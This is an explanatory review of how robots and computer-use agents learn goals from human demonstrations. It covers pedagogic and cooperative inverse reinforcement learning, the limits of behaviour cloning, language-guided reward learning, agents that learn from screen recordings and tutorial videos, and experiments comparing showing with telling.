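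The researchers then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing. So a machine can benefit from teaching without recognising it, as long as the teacher's extra steps happen to be informative under the machine's own assumptions. For example, a step on a safe orange tile is good evidence that orange is safe, even if the person took it only to teach.

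Showing had almost no downside in this game. Safe tiles and extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points. An owner clearing a table after dinner spends her own time on every extra trip, so she will probably do much less showing.

The 2020 paper also had new participants watch single demonstrations from the coloured-tile task and judge which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a further factor of only 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the teacher acted rather than from the learner's knowledge that it was teaching.

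A demonstration can teach even when it fails. Ho and colleagues describe someone demonstrating a can opener that is too poor to cut the lid. The exaggerated squeeze and turn still show how can openers work. An observer who learned only from results would conclude that squeezing the handles does nothing.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

People in these experiments taught because the researchers paid them to. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a similar incentive into the learning problem. The paper describes two flaws in a robot that watches someone, infers her reward function and adopts it. First, a robot that watches a person get coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, instead of wanting her to have it. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot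 where the spare coffee is, or what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate.

Cooperative IRL is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on their actions and on the human's preferences, $\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$. Because they earn more reward if the robot knows what she wants, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules require neither.

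In one example, a human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. The robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

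Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each leads to 51 pairs, worth 51. Making one of each is better whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects expert demonstrations.

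They also simulated a person guiding a robot across a map, under 500 different sets of rewards. The expert went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher that took the robot's inferences into account visited other valuable places too, and the robot performed better afterwards. The robot learned most when it expected its teacher to be good but imperfect. If it expected perfection, too many goals would explain the same path.

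Solving such games takes a lot of computation. The original method has to consider every rule that assigns one human action to each possible goal. With four actions and ten recipes as the possible goals, that is $4^{10}$ rules, or more than a million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by calculating the human's best response directly for each goal, which let them solve larger games. In those games, the simulated human took less efficient actions that were better signals of its goal, and the robot used them to learn faster.

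*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combined cooperative IRL with the ideas of Shafto and colleagues in a simulated kitchen. In one scene, the human wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A robot using standard IRL assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal, and it fails to infer that she wants soup. A robot that expects her to teach it learns more from the same actions. It reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it treats her waiting as evidence that she wants soup.

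Fisac and colleagues then ran the game using four recipes and simulated humans who made mistakes at different rates. In the table, $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise level $\lambda$ in the noisy-choice formula, so a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

| Simulated human | Correct meal under standard IRL | Correct meal when both sides reason about teaching |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
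| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The jump from 46% to 97% is large, but the human was simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model of her predicted, which a real cook would not. Both players' behaviour also differs between the two columns, so we can't tell from them how much a robot gains by expecting to be taught if the human's behaviour stays the same.

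Caselles-Dupré and colleagues report a similar benefit for a pair of simulated robot arms that stack blocks, one as teacher and the other as learner. Each arm earned an extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its own movements. The pair learned faster and with less ambiguity than a pair without these rewards, especially when there were few demonstrations. However, both arms used the same method to infer goals.

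Two players who reason about teaching can still misunderstand each other if they settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a blue and a red button who wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. She could press blue for blue, which seems natural. But if she believes that the robot takes blue to mean red, she should press blue when she wants red, and a robot that knows this will respond correctly. Either convention works as long as both players use it.

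### When the learner assumes too much

A robot in a real kitchen does not know whether its owner is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse for a robot to miss teaching or to assume it wrongly. They compare a literal learner, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, with a pedagogic learner, which assumes that she is choosing her actions to teach.

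In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. Suppose it initially gives each answer a probability of one half. A person who isn't teaching walks on the grass and the pavement equally often if grass is allowed, and always uses the pavement if it isn't. A person who is teaching also keeps off forbidden grass, but always walks on the grass if it is allowed, because this leaves the robot in no doubt.

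The robot now sees somebody walk on the pavement. A literal learner gives "grass is allowed" a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A pedagogic learner reasons that a teacher would have used the grass if she could. It therefore replaces the first 0.5 in both the numerator and the denominator with 0, which makes the probability zero. If the person was just on her way home, the learner has become certain on only weak evidence. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so the learner could not correct the mistake later.

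The literal learner makes the opposite mistake with a real teacher. The teacher has ruled out the possibility that grass is allowed, but the learner still assigns it a probability of one in three.

Similarly, suppose the owner clears the plates from the dinner table but leaves the salad bowl because the phone rings. A pedagogic robot may conclude that the bowl has to stay, since a teacher who wanted it gone would have made sure to move it. Infants may make a similar mistake in the A-not-B game if they treat a friendly adult's choice of hiding place as a lesson about where toys belong.

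There are four possible pairings of robot and person in the grass example. The table gives two measures of how well the robot does in each, averaged over the cases where grass is and isn't allowed. The first is how often the robot's best guess is right. The second is the squared difference between the probability it assigns to grass being allowed and the truth, which is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if it isn't.

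| Robot | Person | Best guess is right | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Teaching | 100% | 0 |
| Literal | Teaching | 100% | 0.06 |
| Literal | Not teaching | 75% | 0.17 |
| Pedagogic | Not teaching | 75% | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Let $H_0$ be a person who isn't teaching and $H_1$ one who is, $R_0$ a literal robot and $R_1$ a pedagogic one, and $U$ the payoff for a pair. The proof works down the table one row at a time:

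1. $R_1$ is by definition the best response to a person who is teaching, so no other robot does better with $H_1$. Therefore $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$.
2. $H_1$ is a person who has adjusted her behaviour to help a literal robot, so $R_0$ does at least as well with her as with $H_0$. Therefore $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$.
3. $R_0$ is the best response to a person who isn't teaching, so no other robot does better with $H_0$. Therefore $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$.

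A literal learner with a teaching human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a human who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan write that the pedagogic learner "always" does worse in this comparison, which is slightly too strong because the proof allows ties. The proof's second step also requires that a person's attempts to teach never make a literal learner do worse. The person can be irrational in other ways, but a confusing teacher could violate this condition.

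The ranking compares robots that are dealing with different people, so it doesn't tell a designer which robot to build. That depends on how many owners will teach. In the grass example, if a share $q$ of owners teach, the literal robot's average squared error is $q/18 + (1-q)/6$ and the pedagogic robot's is $(1-q)/4$. The pedagogic robot is better only if more than 60% of owners teach. The threshold would be different in another game.

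Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the human demonstrations from Ho's coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant.

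With simulated teachers, the pedagogic robot was the more accurate of the two, as expected. The problem therefore comes from differences between real teachers and the model of them, even though Ho and colleagues had chosen the model's settings to match those teachers' behaviour.

Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people asked to teach do so only some of the time. The model of teaching fit 70% of the teaching group better than the model of doing did. When the researchers simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

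This accounts for only part of the result. Milli and Dragan point out that the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one after a ten-point drop. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and those departures lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

A more accurate model of people may not help a robot infer their goals. The model predicts actions from goals, whereas the robot needs to infer goals from actions. Suppose that one action occurs only under the first goal, another only under the second, and a third under both. Either of the first two actions reveals the goal, so predicting them more accurately does not improve the inference. Only accuracy about the shared action matters. In Milli and Dragan's numerical example, one model rates nine observed actions as four times as likely as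 another model does, but gives the nine true goals a lower joint probability (12.5% compared with 14.8%).

### Noticing that someone is teaching

A robot could try to infer whether the person is teaching, instead of always assuming that they are or that they aren't. In the grass example, suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the person is teaching. After seeing the person walk on the pavement, it lowers that probability to 40% and gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 20%. If half of all people teach, its average squared error is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for the literal robot and 0.125 for the pedagogic one.

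A single walk along a pavement is poor evidence that the person is teaching. An inefficient action, such as looping between two tiles, is better evidence, because a person who only wants to reach the goal has little reason to do it. The simulated observer in the 2020 paper by Ho and colleagues uses such evidence to infer both the rewards and whether the demonstrator means to inform. It gave a higher probability of an intention to inform when people had been showing than when they had been doing. An open signal, such as a look into the robot's camera, would be another clue, and the robot could use it before the demonstration starts.

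Milli and Dragan's results suggest that even a perfect detector of teaching would not be enough. Everyone in the teaching group had agreed to teach, so with such a detector the pedagogic robot would have treated them all as teachers, as it already did, and gained nothing. The robot also needs to know how each person teaches. When the researchers gave the pedagogic robot a model that blends teaching with doing, the model predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's estimates of the rewards did not improve.

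People also change what they are doing during a lesson. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) describes how people teach robots when nobody has told them how or when to intervene. They respond to triggers, which are robot behaviors that conflict with how they understand the task or the robot. One person stepped in because the robot failed "to even touch the box", and another because its movements were too erratic. Good performance could also be a trigger. This suggests that a robot should expect teaching soon after it does something its owner did not expect, and should be more cautious about inferring what its owner wants from times when she ignores it.

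### Helping people teach

The literal robot did well with Ho's participants because their detours were useful to it. Milli and Dragan suggest building on this by making robots easier for people to teach, instead of making robots that assume more about people.

Most people do not find the best lesson for a machine without guidance. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) asked people to teach a virtual robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, using labelled examples rather than movements. In one version, the faces had 16 features with two possible values each, giving 65,536 different faces. A face counted as angry if its brows rose at the outer ends and its mouth turned down, whatever the other 14 features were.

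Four examples are enough to teach this. The teacher shows an angry face, then a second angry face with the other 14 features reversed, which proves that none of them matters. She then shows two faces that are not angry, one with only the brows changed and one with only the mouth changed, which proves that both are necessary.

Of 80 people who taught the robot various faces without advice, 17 gave enough examples to rule out every wrong possibility, and only one did so with the fewest examples needed. Of another 80 who received step-by-step instructions, 41 gave enough examples, 17 of them using the fewest needed. After the minimum number of examples, the robot classified 82% of faces correctly if its teacher had received instructions, and 39% otherwise. The robot answered "not sure" unless every remaining possibility agreed, so the lower figure reflects unanswered questions, not wrong answers.

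People didn't always know when they had taught badly. Fifty-seven of the 80 people given instructions reported no problems, but only 17 had followed the instructions perfectly. Vaguer advice also helped, but less than the exact steps. It told people to vary the angry faces widely and to choose other faces that were almost angry. Some people who received this advice weren't sure how many faces to show or when to stop.

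An owner could apply the same idea in her kitchen. To teach a robot that the crystal glasses stay out of the dishwasher, she could put an ordinary glass in and leave a crystal glass of the same size and shape on the counter. The robot would learn less from seeing a plate in the dishwasher and a vase on the table, because a plate and a vase differ in too many ways.

A teacher will teach even better if she can see what the robot has misunderstood. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a learner indicate where it expected each object to go just before the teacher placed it. In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape.

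Some learners started with a strong belief that everything goes in the nearest bin. When these learners revealed their predictions, people gave them more examples from the outer ring, and the learners did better. This feedback made no difference to the final performance of learners that started without such a bias. Other learners could not perceive shape, so they could never learn the second rule. With feedback, people kept teaching these learners for longer, and the learners ended up slightly worse. However, their teachers had a more accurate idea of what they could do.

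Huang and colleagues repeated the test in person with 17 students and a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, which turned its head towards the bin it predicted the student would use. The researchers did not explain the gesture. Nine students realised it showed the robot's current guess at the sorting rule, and their robot learned better than it had without feedback. The other eight thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to show it had understood, and feedback did not improve their teaching.

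## Learning whole tasks by demonstration in robots and computer agents

Many robots that learn from demonstrations never infer a goal, because engineers train them by behaviour cloning.

A person performs the task, often by steering the robot's arms, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Engineers then train a neural network to predict each recorded action from the accompanying image and instruction. To do the task, the robot takes a picture, carries out the action the network predicts, and repeats these steps until the task is done.

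A review of robot models, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), gives the simplest measure of the network's error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(o,\,l,\,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\|\pi_\theta(o,l) - a\|^2\,\Big]$$

Here $o$ is an image, $l$ is an instruction and $a$ is the action the demonstrator took. $\pi_\theta(o,l)$ is the action the policy predicts, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the recorded dataset $D$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize this average. The formula compares only movements, so a movement that drops a plate just short of the dishwasher can score nearly as well as one that puts it inside.

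Averaging also causes trouble when a task can be done well in several ways. Suppose the owner reaches around the left side of the vase half the time and around the right side the other half. The prediction with the smallest squared error lies halfway between, which would send the robot's hand into the vase. Newer policies avoid this by learning the range of actions people take and picking one.

### Small errors that grow

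A skilled demonstrator makes few mistakes, so her demonstrations seldom show how to recover from one. If the robot grips a plate slightly off centre, its camera image will differ from everything in the recordings. Its next prediction is then less reliable and may take it further off course. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot encounters.

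Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If it recovered from every mistake immediately, it would get one step wrong on average. If its first mistake made it get every later step wrong, it would get about 37 steps wrong on average. In a task twice as long, it would get about 114 wrong, roughly three times as many.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert labels the situations that the learner reaches, as well as those she would reach herself. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the loop:

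1. The expert and the learner share control. In round $t$, the policy in charge is $\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\,\hat\pi_t$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $\hat\pi_t$ is the learner's, and $\beta_t$ is the expert's share.
2. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each situation that came up.
3. The engineer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the learner on everything, and starts the next round.

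Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods in both games.

An owner would find it tedious to say what she would have done at every moment of a robot's failed attempt. Later versions require less of her. *InfraVLA* (2026), which trains a robot to navigate with help from fixed cameras, lets the robot drive until it strays too far from the demonstrated path. A supervisor takes over at some point between the last moment it was on course and the moment it strayed too far, and only the drive back goes into the training data.

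Many behaviour cloning policies now also predict a short sequence of actions at once, which leaves fewer points at which an error can affect the next decision. According to *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), recent analysis credits part of this method's success to smaller compounding errors. The method doesn't eliminate these errors, because the training data still leave out situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists this gap as a limitation of every form of behaviour cloning.

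*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) measured how six VLAs cope with unfamiliar conditions, applying disturbances one at a time and then together. In the most affected condition, combining them changed 34.5% of outcomes in ways the separate tests had not revealed, causing both new failures and unexpected successes. A robot that copes with dim light and a moved plate separately may therefore still fail when it faces both at once. The disturbances were external, so the figure is only indirect evidence about how well the models recover from their own mistakes.

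### The right action for the wrong reason

A policy can predict every recorded action correctly and still have learned the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings of the driver can predict most of the braking from the light alone. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network that relies on the light has no cue to brake. Hiding the dashboard would force the network to use the view of the road instead, so more information can make a cloned policy worse.

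They proposed to fix this by letting the policy act or asking the expert to find out which features really matter, but they tested the idea only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied a common special case, in which the misleading feature is the previous action. People usually do something similar from one moment to the next, so a policy that can infer its last action may just repeat it.

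*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states what a good policy should do instead. If $u$ is what should determine the action, such as a plate's shape and position, and $v$ is something that merely accompanies it, such as the pattern of the tablecloth, then

$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$$

Once the policy has accounted for the plate, the tablecloth should make no difference. A policy is likely to break this rule when $v$ is easier to learn than $u$ and the two are correlated in the training data.

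Large robot models can still learn the wrong meaning for an instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models with instructions about position (top or bottom) and colour (red or blue), in arrangements that separated cues which had gone together in training. GR00T-N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, got 100% of the position instructions right but only 5% of the colour instructions. It scored far below the 50% expected from guessing because it had learned to respond to the word "red" by moving down, without checking where the red object was.

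Visual details can also override the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes policies that infer a task from some visual detail and carry it out even when the instruction asks for another. By blocking the models' attention to parts of the input, the researchers found that such details pull the planned action towards the wrong task in the early layers. Later layers correct this in only some models.

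*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tests for this failure directly. In training, each group of tasks is always shown from its own camera angle. The test swaps the angles and counts how often the robot performs the task paired with that angle in training instead of the one in the instruction.

An owner could create such a shortcut without knowing it. If she always demonstrated clearing the table in the evening and watering the plants in the morning, the robot might learn to choose between the tasks by the light from the window. It would then seem to follow her instructions until she asked it to clear the table in the morning, when it would water the plants instead.

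### Using words to say what to ignore

She could avoid this by demonstrating both jobs at different times of day, or by telling the robot that the time of day doesn't matter. Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues' system for an arm that hands over a mug of coffee, uses the second option.

The language model GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter. The researchers could have deleted the others, but a wrong mark would then have deprived the reward function of something it needed. The penalty for responding to them is gentler:

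$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}\big(1-m^{(j)}\big)\,\Big|\,r_\theta\big(s^{(j)} \mid l\big) - r_\theta\big(s \mid l\big)\Big|$$

The mark $m^{(j)}$ is 1 if GPT-4o labeled number $j$ relevant and 0 otherwise. The situation $s^{(j)}$ is $s$ with random noise added to number $j$, and $r_\theta(s \mid l)$ is the learned reward for $s$ given the instruction $l$. The penalty goes up if noise in a number marked irrelevant changes the reward. Training combines this penalty with the usual IRL objective of explaining the demonstrations, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark.

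In simulation, a person's preferences concerned five things: the mug's angle and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. The person could want more or less of each, or not care about it, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ combinations, excluding the one where the person cares about nothing. The researchers tested how often the learned reward function picked the better of two movements, with the objects in new positions.

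Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. Deleting the irrelevant numbers instead required up to 33% more demonstrations, and worked poorly when the marks came from GPT-4o rather than from the true preferences. The earlier method that needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations also combined IRL with language and received the same instructions, so the saving came from using language to rule out features, not just from adding it to demonstrations.

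In the test on a real arm, two experts guided it by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The learned reward functions were then used to choose the best of a set of recorded movements for preferences that were not in the training data. With GPT-4o's marks, the chosen movements lost 44.8% less of the true reward than the earlier method's choices, and with perfect marks they lost 59.4% less.

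People often give vaguer instructions than these, so Hwang and colleagues also tried commands that left out the object ("Stay close") or what to do about it ("Table"). When GPT-5 used the demonstrations to clarify these commands, its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Of the numbers marked relevant, 53% really were with the vague commands, 71% with the clarified ones, and 79% with commands that were clear from the start. Clarifying the commands slightly reduced the share of relevant numbers that were marked, from 91% to 88%.

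On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the earlier method with vague instructions. An ordinary user should expect a somewhat smaller gain, because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run. Each vague command in this test also concerned only one thing. When the clarification is wrong, the robot learns to ignore the object the person cared about.

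Masked IRL recovers a goal, but only one that can be defined by the 19 numbers it uses to describe the gripper, the person, the laptop and the table. If someone puts a lit candle on the table, the learned reward function can't account for it.

People may say useful things if asked to talk while they demonstrate a task to a robot. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) asked 11 people to guide a robot arm through six tasks while speaking aloud. Participants named obstacles, described how carefully to move, and pointed out their own mistakes ("Oop, bad grip"). Some looked at every relevant object before they began. Behaviour cloning on the movements alone would copy the bad grip along with the good ones. The study did not train a robot on what people said, so it shows only that their speech contains this information.

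### From a screen recording to a workflow

People can demonstrate a computer task by recording their screen. Suppose the owner pays her household bills each month and copies the amounts into a spreadsheet. Older office software could record her clicks and replay them, but the replay failed when a button moved or a bill came in a different format.

*UI-Mate* (2026) presents an agent from Tencent that uses a recording as a guide instead. The recorder saves each mouse and keyboard action with screenshots from before and after. A vision-language model then describes what the screen showed, what the person did and why, and how to find what she clicked on. The model also divides the recording into subtasks, each with a short goal, a list of steps and a condition that shows when it is complete. The owner can correct this workflow before attaching it to a new task.

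When the agent runs, it receives a checklist of all the subtasks but detailed steps only for the current one. The steps contain no screen coordinates, so the agent must find each button on the live screen. If the workflow doesn't match the screen, the screen takes priority. The agent moves on to the next subtask once the screen meets the condition for completing the current one.

An agent trained this way could easily learn a new shortcut of copying the next step of the workflow without looking at the screen. To prevent this, the developers included training examples in which the workflow partly or completely failed to match the screen. They also left small steps, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, out of the workflows so the agent had to work those out itself.

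A single demonstration raised the average scores of the 27-billion-parameter version on three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Without demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 33 long office tasks, partial credit | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| The same 33 tasks, fully completed | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 very long tasks, mostly making video games | 76.8% | 81.2% |

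The largest gain partly reflects selection, because the developers chose the 30 OSWorld tasks from those that their agent failed on its own but a stronger agent could solve. Even so, the agent did worse on four of the 30 with a demonstration. The recordings were also better than most people would make. For the office tasks, a stronger AI agent made them, and human annotators completed unfinished parts and removed detours.

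One of the game tasks shows how a demonstration can supply a detail that an instruction leaves out. The agent had to choose which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it picked the right bullet but attached it to one copy of the character in one level. The demonstrator had changed the character's reusable template, and the agent that received the demonstration did the same. The two operations look almost identical on the screen, but only the change to the template applies to the rest of the game.

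UI-Mate therefore recovers a goal for each part of a task as well as the steps, and it can adjust when the screen changes. How well it adjusts when the task changes is much less clear, because every score in the table comes from a demonstration of the same task the agent then had to do. The developers also collected 45 human demonstrations of related tasks with different names, values and starting conditions, but have tried only ten of them. The ten helped overall after someone repeated the demonstrated segment to match the number of items in the new task, but the results were still unstable.

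### Watching tutorials

The internet holds a huge number of demonstrations that were not made for machines. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could look up a tutorial as a person would. Their system searches YouTube, discards irrelevant videos, and uses a vision-language model to infer each click and keystroke from changes on the screen. It cuts the videos into short clips and writes an objective for each clip. Before every action, the agent picks the most useful clip or none.

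They found suitable videos for 211 OSWorld tasks and compared several kinds of help on them. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini throughout.

| Help given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| Written tutorials from the web | 44.0% |
| Transcripts of the videos | 46.7% |
| One whole video, as a single sequence | 45.8% |
| Clips described in text, without screenshots | 45.6% |
| Clips with screenshots, one video per task | 46.9% |
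| Clips with screenshots, 3.6 videos per task on average | 50.3% |

Adding screenshots to the video clips raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. This is a fairer comparison of showing and telling than clips against written tutorials, because the content and the way of selecting it were the same with and without screenshots. The clips beat the written tutorials by 6.3 points, but the tutorials came from a different search, and the agent received them as one long document at every step.

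The table also shows that a demonstration by itself helps little. Neither a whole video nor a single video cut into clips did better than no help. The best result was about seven more successes than with no help.

On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the agent succeeded 47.3% of the time with no help, 47.9% with transcripts and 51.5% with video clips. Most of the improvement was on tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. There, transcripts alone raised success from 33.9% to 42.0% and clips raised it to 44.1%, so transcripts gave most of the improvement that clips did.

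Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, turned videos into training data on a much larger scale. They trained a model to infer from two consecutive screens the action that led from one to the other, using about 600,000 examples that a program had collected by browsing the web. They then applied the model to 53,125 tutorial videos covering 69 applications and obtained one sequence of actions from each video.

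Fine-tuning on these sequences improved two open models. On OSWorld, the success rate of Qwen 2.5-VL, a general model that started with almost no skill at using computers, rose from 1.9% to 13.0%. UI-TARS-1.5, which already specialised in computer use, improved from 27.3% to 31.1% on OSWorld and from 18.1% to 24.0% on a benchmark of Windows tasks.

The results depended on how accurately the actions were inferred. In a test, Song and colleagues' model got 91.7% of actions right, including details such as where the person clicked, compared with 72.3% for an earlier labelling method. When they fine-tuned UI-TARS on the same videos with the earlier method's labels, its scores fell below their starting levels, to 23.8% on OSWorld and 12.9% on Windows. Even at 91.7% accuracy, many demonstrations contain errors. If errors are independent, a video with 20 actions has only about an 18% chance of being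 labelled entirely correctly.

The researchers also gave the sequences to other models as examples to consult during a task. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.9% both without examples and with only the video frames. Labelling the actions raised this to 44.4%, and adding a written explanation of each step raised it to 45.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 followed a similar pattern. Frames alone didn't help here, just as text alone didn't help in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. These agents seem to benefit from a video only when text explains what the person is doing in it.

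Much of what a tutorial teaches is how an application works, and newer models already have more of that knowledge. In *UI-Mate*'s comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld without any demonstration. Demonstrations should stay useful for longer when they teach private knowledge, such as which spreadsheet a user works in and how she names her files.

### Separating the goal from the steps

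A recording of everyday computer use can mix several tasks and, unlike a tutorial, has no title that states its purpose. The user might start paying bills, answer a message from her sister, and go back to the bills. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that separates the tasks in such recordings and then describes each one in two ways. One description breaks the goal into smaller goals. The other gives the order of the steps, including any that repeat for each item in a list or until a condition holds. A final stage combines the two descriptions.

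An agent that learns only the steps of a demonstration can fail when circumstances change. A recording of the owner entering three bills contains three similar sequences of clicks. If the agent learns only those clicks, it will enter three bills next month even if there are four. To enter all four, it has to learn to repeat the sequence for each bill.

Two language models judged the system's results on 38 recordings of people at work. The first judged that the system had identified the assigned task in 95% of the recordings, and the second in 89%. The first also rated 75% of the system's step descriptions as accurate, compared with 30% for the best existing method.

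Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions help an agent with new tasks. For each of 20 families of tasks, their system analysed one successful demonstration, and a language model turned the analysis into written instructions for an agent. The agent solved 18.6% of other tasks from the same families, compared with 14.3% for the best alternative way of using the demonstration, 8.6% with no instructions and 10.0% with instructions written by human experts. These percentages would correspond to 13, 10, 6 and 7 successes out of 70, so the differences may reflect only a few tasks.

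Their system looks for sequences and repetition but not for choices, because a recording shows only what the person did, not what she would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the owner would phone the electricity company if a bill were twice its usual size. If she makes the recording in a month when every bill is normal, it won't show this rule, and the agent will pay a doubled bill when one arrives, though she could have told it the rule in one sentence.

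## Showing compared with telling in teaching games

Some rules, like the one about doubled bills, are easier to tell than to show. Researchers at Princeton University tested how far this advantage extends by having people teach each other the rules of a computer game, some by typing and others by playing.

### A game with hidden values

In the game in *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), each round showed the learner twenty objects in four clusters. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around the screen, enough time to visit one cluster, and scored the total value of the objects the robot collected. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles earned points, squares lost them and triangles were worth nothing, while colour indicated how many points a circle or square earned or lost. Pink circles, worth 8 to 10 points each, were the best objects for half of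 the learners, and yellow circles were the best for the other half.

The teacher watched each round and then gave a lesson. Some teachers typed as many messages as they liked, of any length. Others replayed the round while the learner watched. Their score in the replay didn't count, so they could pick up a bad object as part of the lesson. All the teachers could see each object's value, but only some could also see its shape and colour.

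The researchers analysed 164 pairs who played ten rounds. Another 111 people played alone as controls. Of these, 56 could see the values and averaged 168 points, about what a learner who had mastered the rules would score. The other 55 saw only shapes and colours, had no teacher, and averaged 59 points through trial and error.

| Average score of learners taught by | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
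|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 (42 pairs) | 59 (39 pairs) |
| Demonstration | 98 (36 pairs) | 105 (47 pairs) |

Typed lessons from teachers who couldn't see shapes and colours were no better than having no teacher. Teachers who shared the learner's view wrote about circles and colours, while those who didn't wrote about positions or what the learner had just done, as in "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1". Comments like these are little help when the learner faces a new set of objects.

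Demonstration still worked when the teacher couldn't see an object's features, because the learner could. A teacher who knows only that an object is worth 9 can still steer towards it, and the learner sees that it is a pink circle. A robot's owner is in a similar position, since she doesn't know which features of her kitchen the robot's network detects. Demonstration still requires the robot to perceive the feature that matters.

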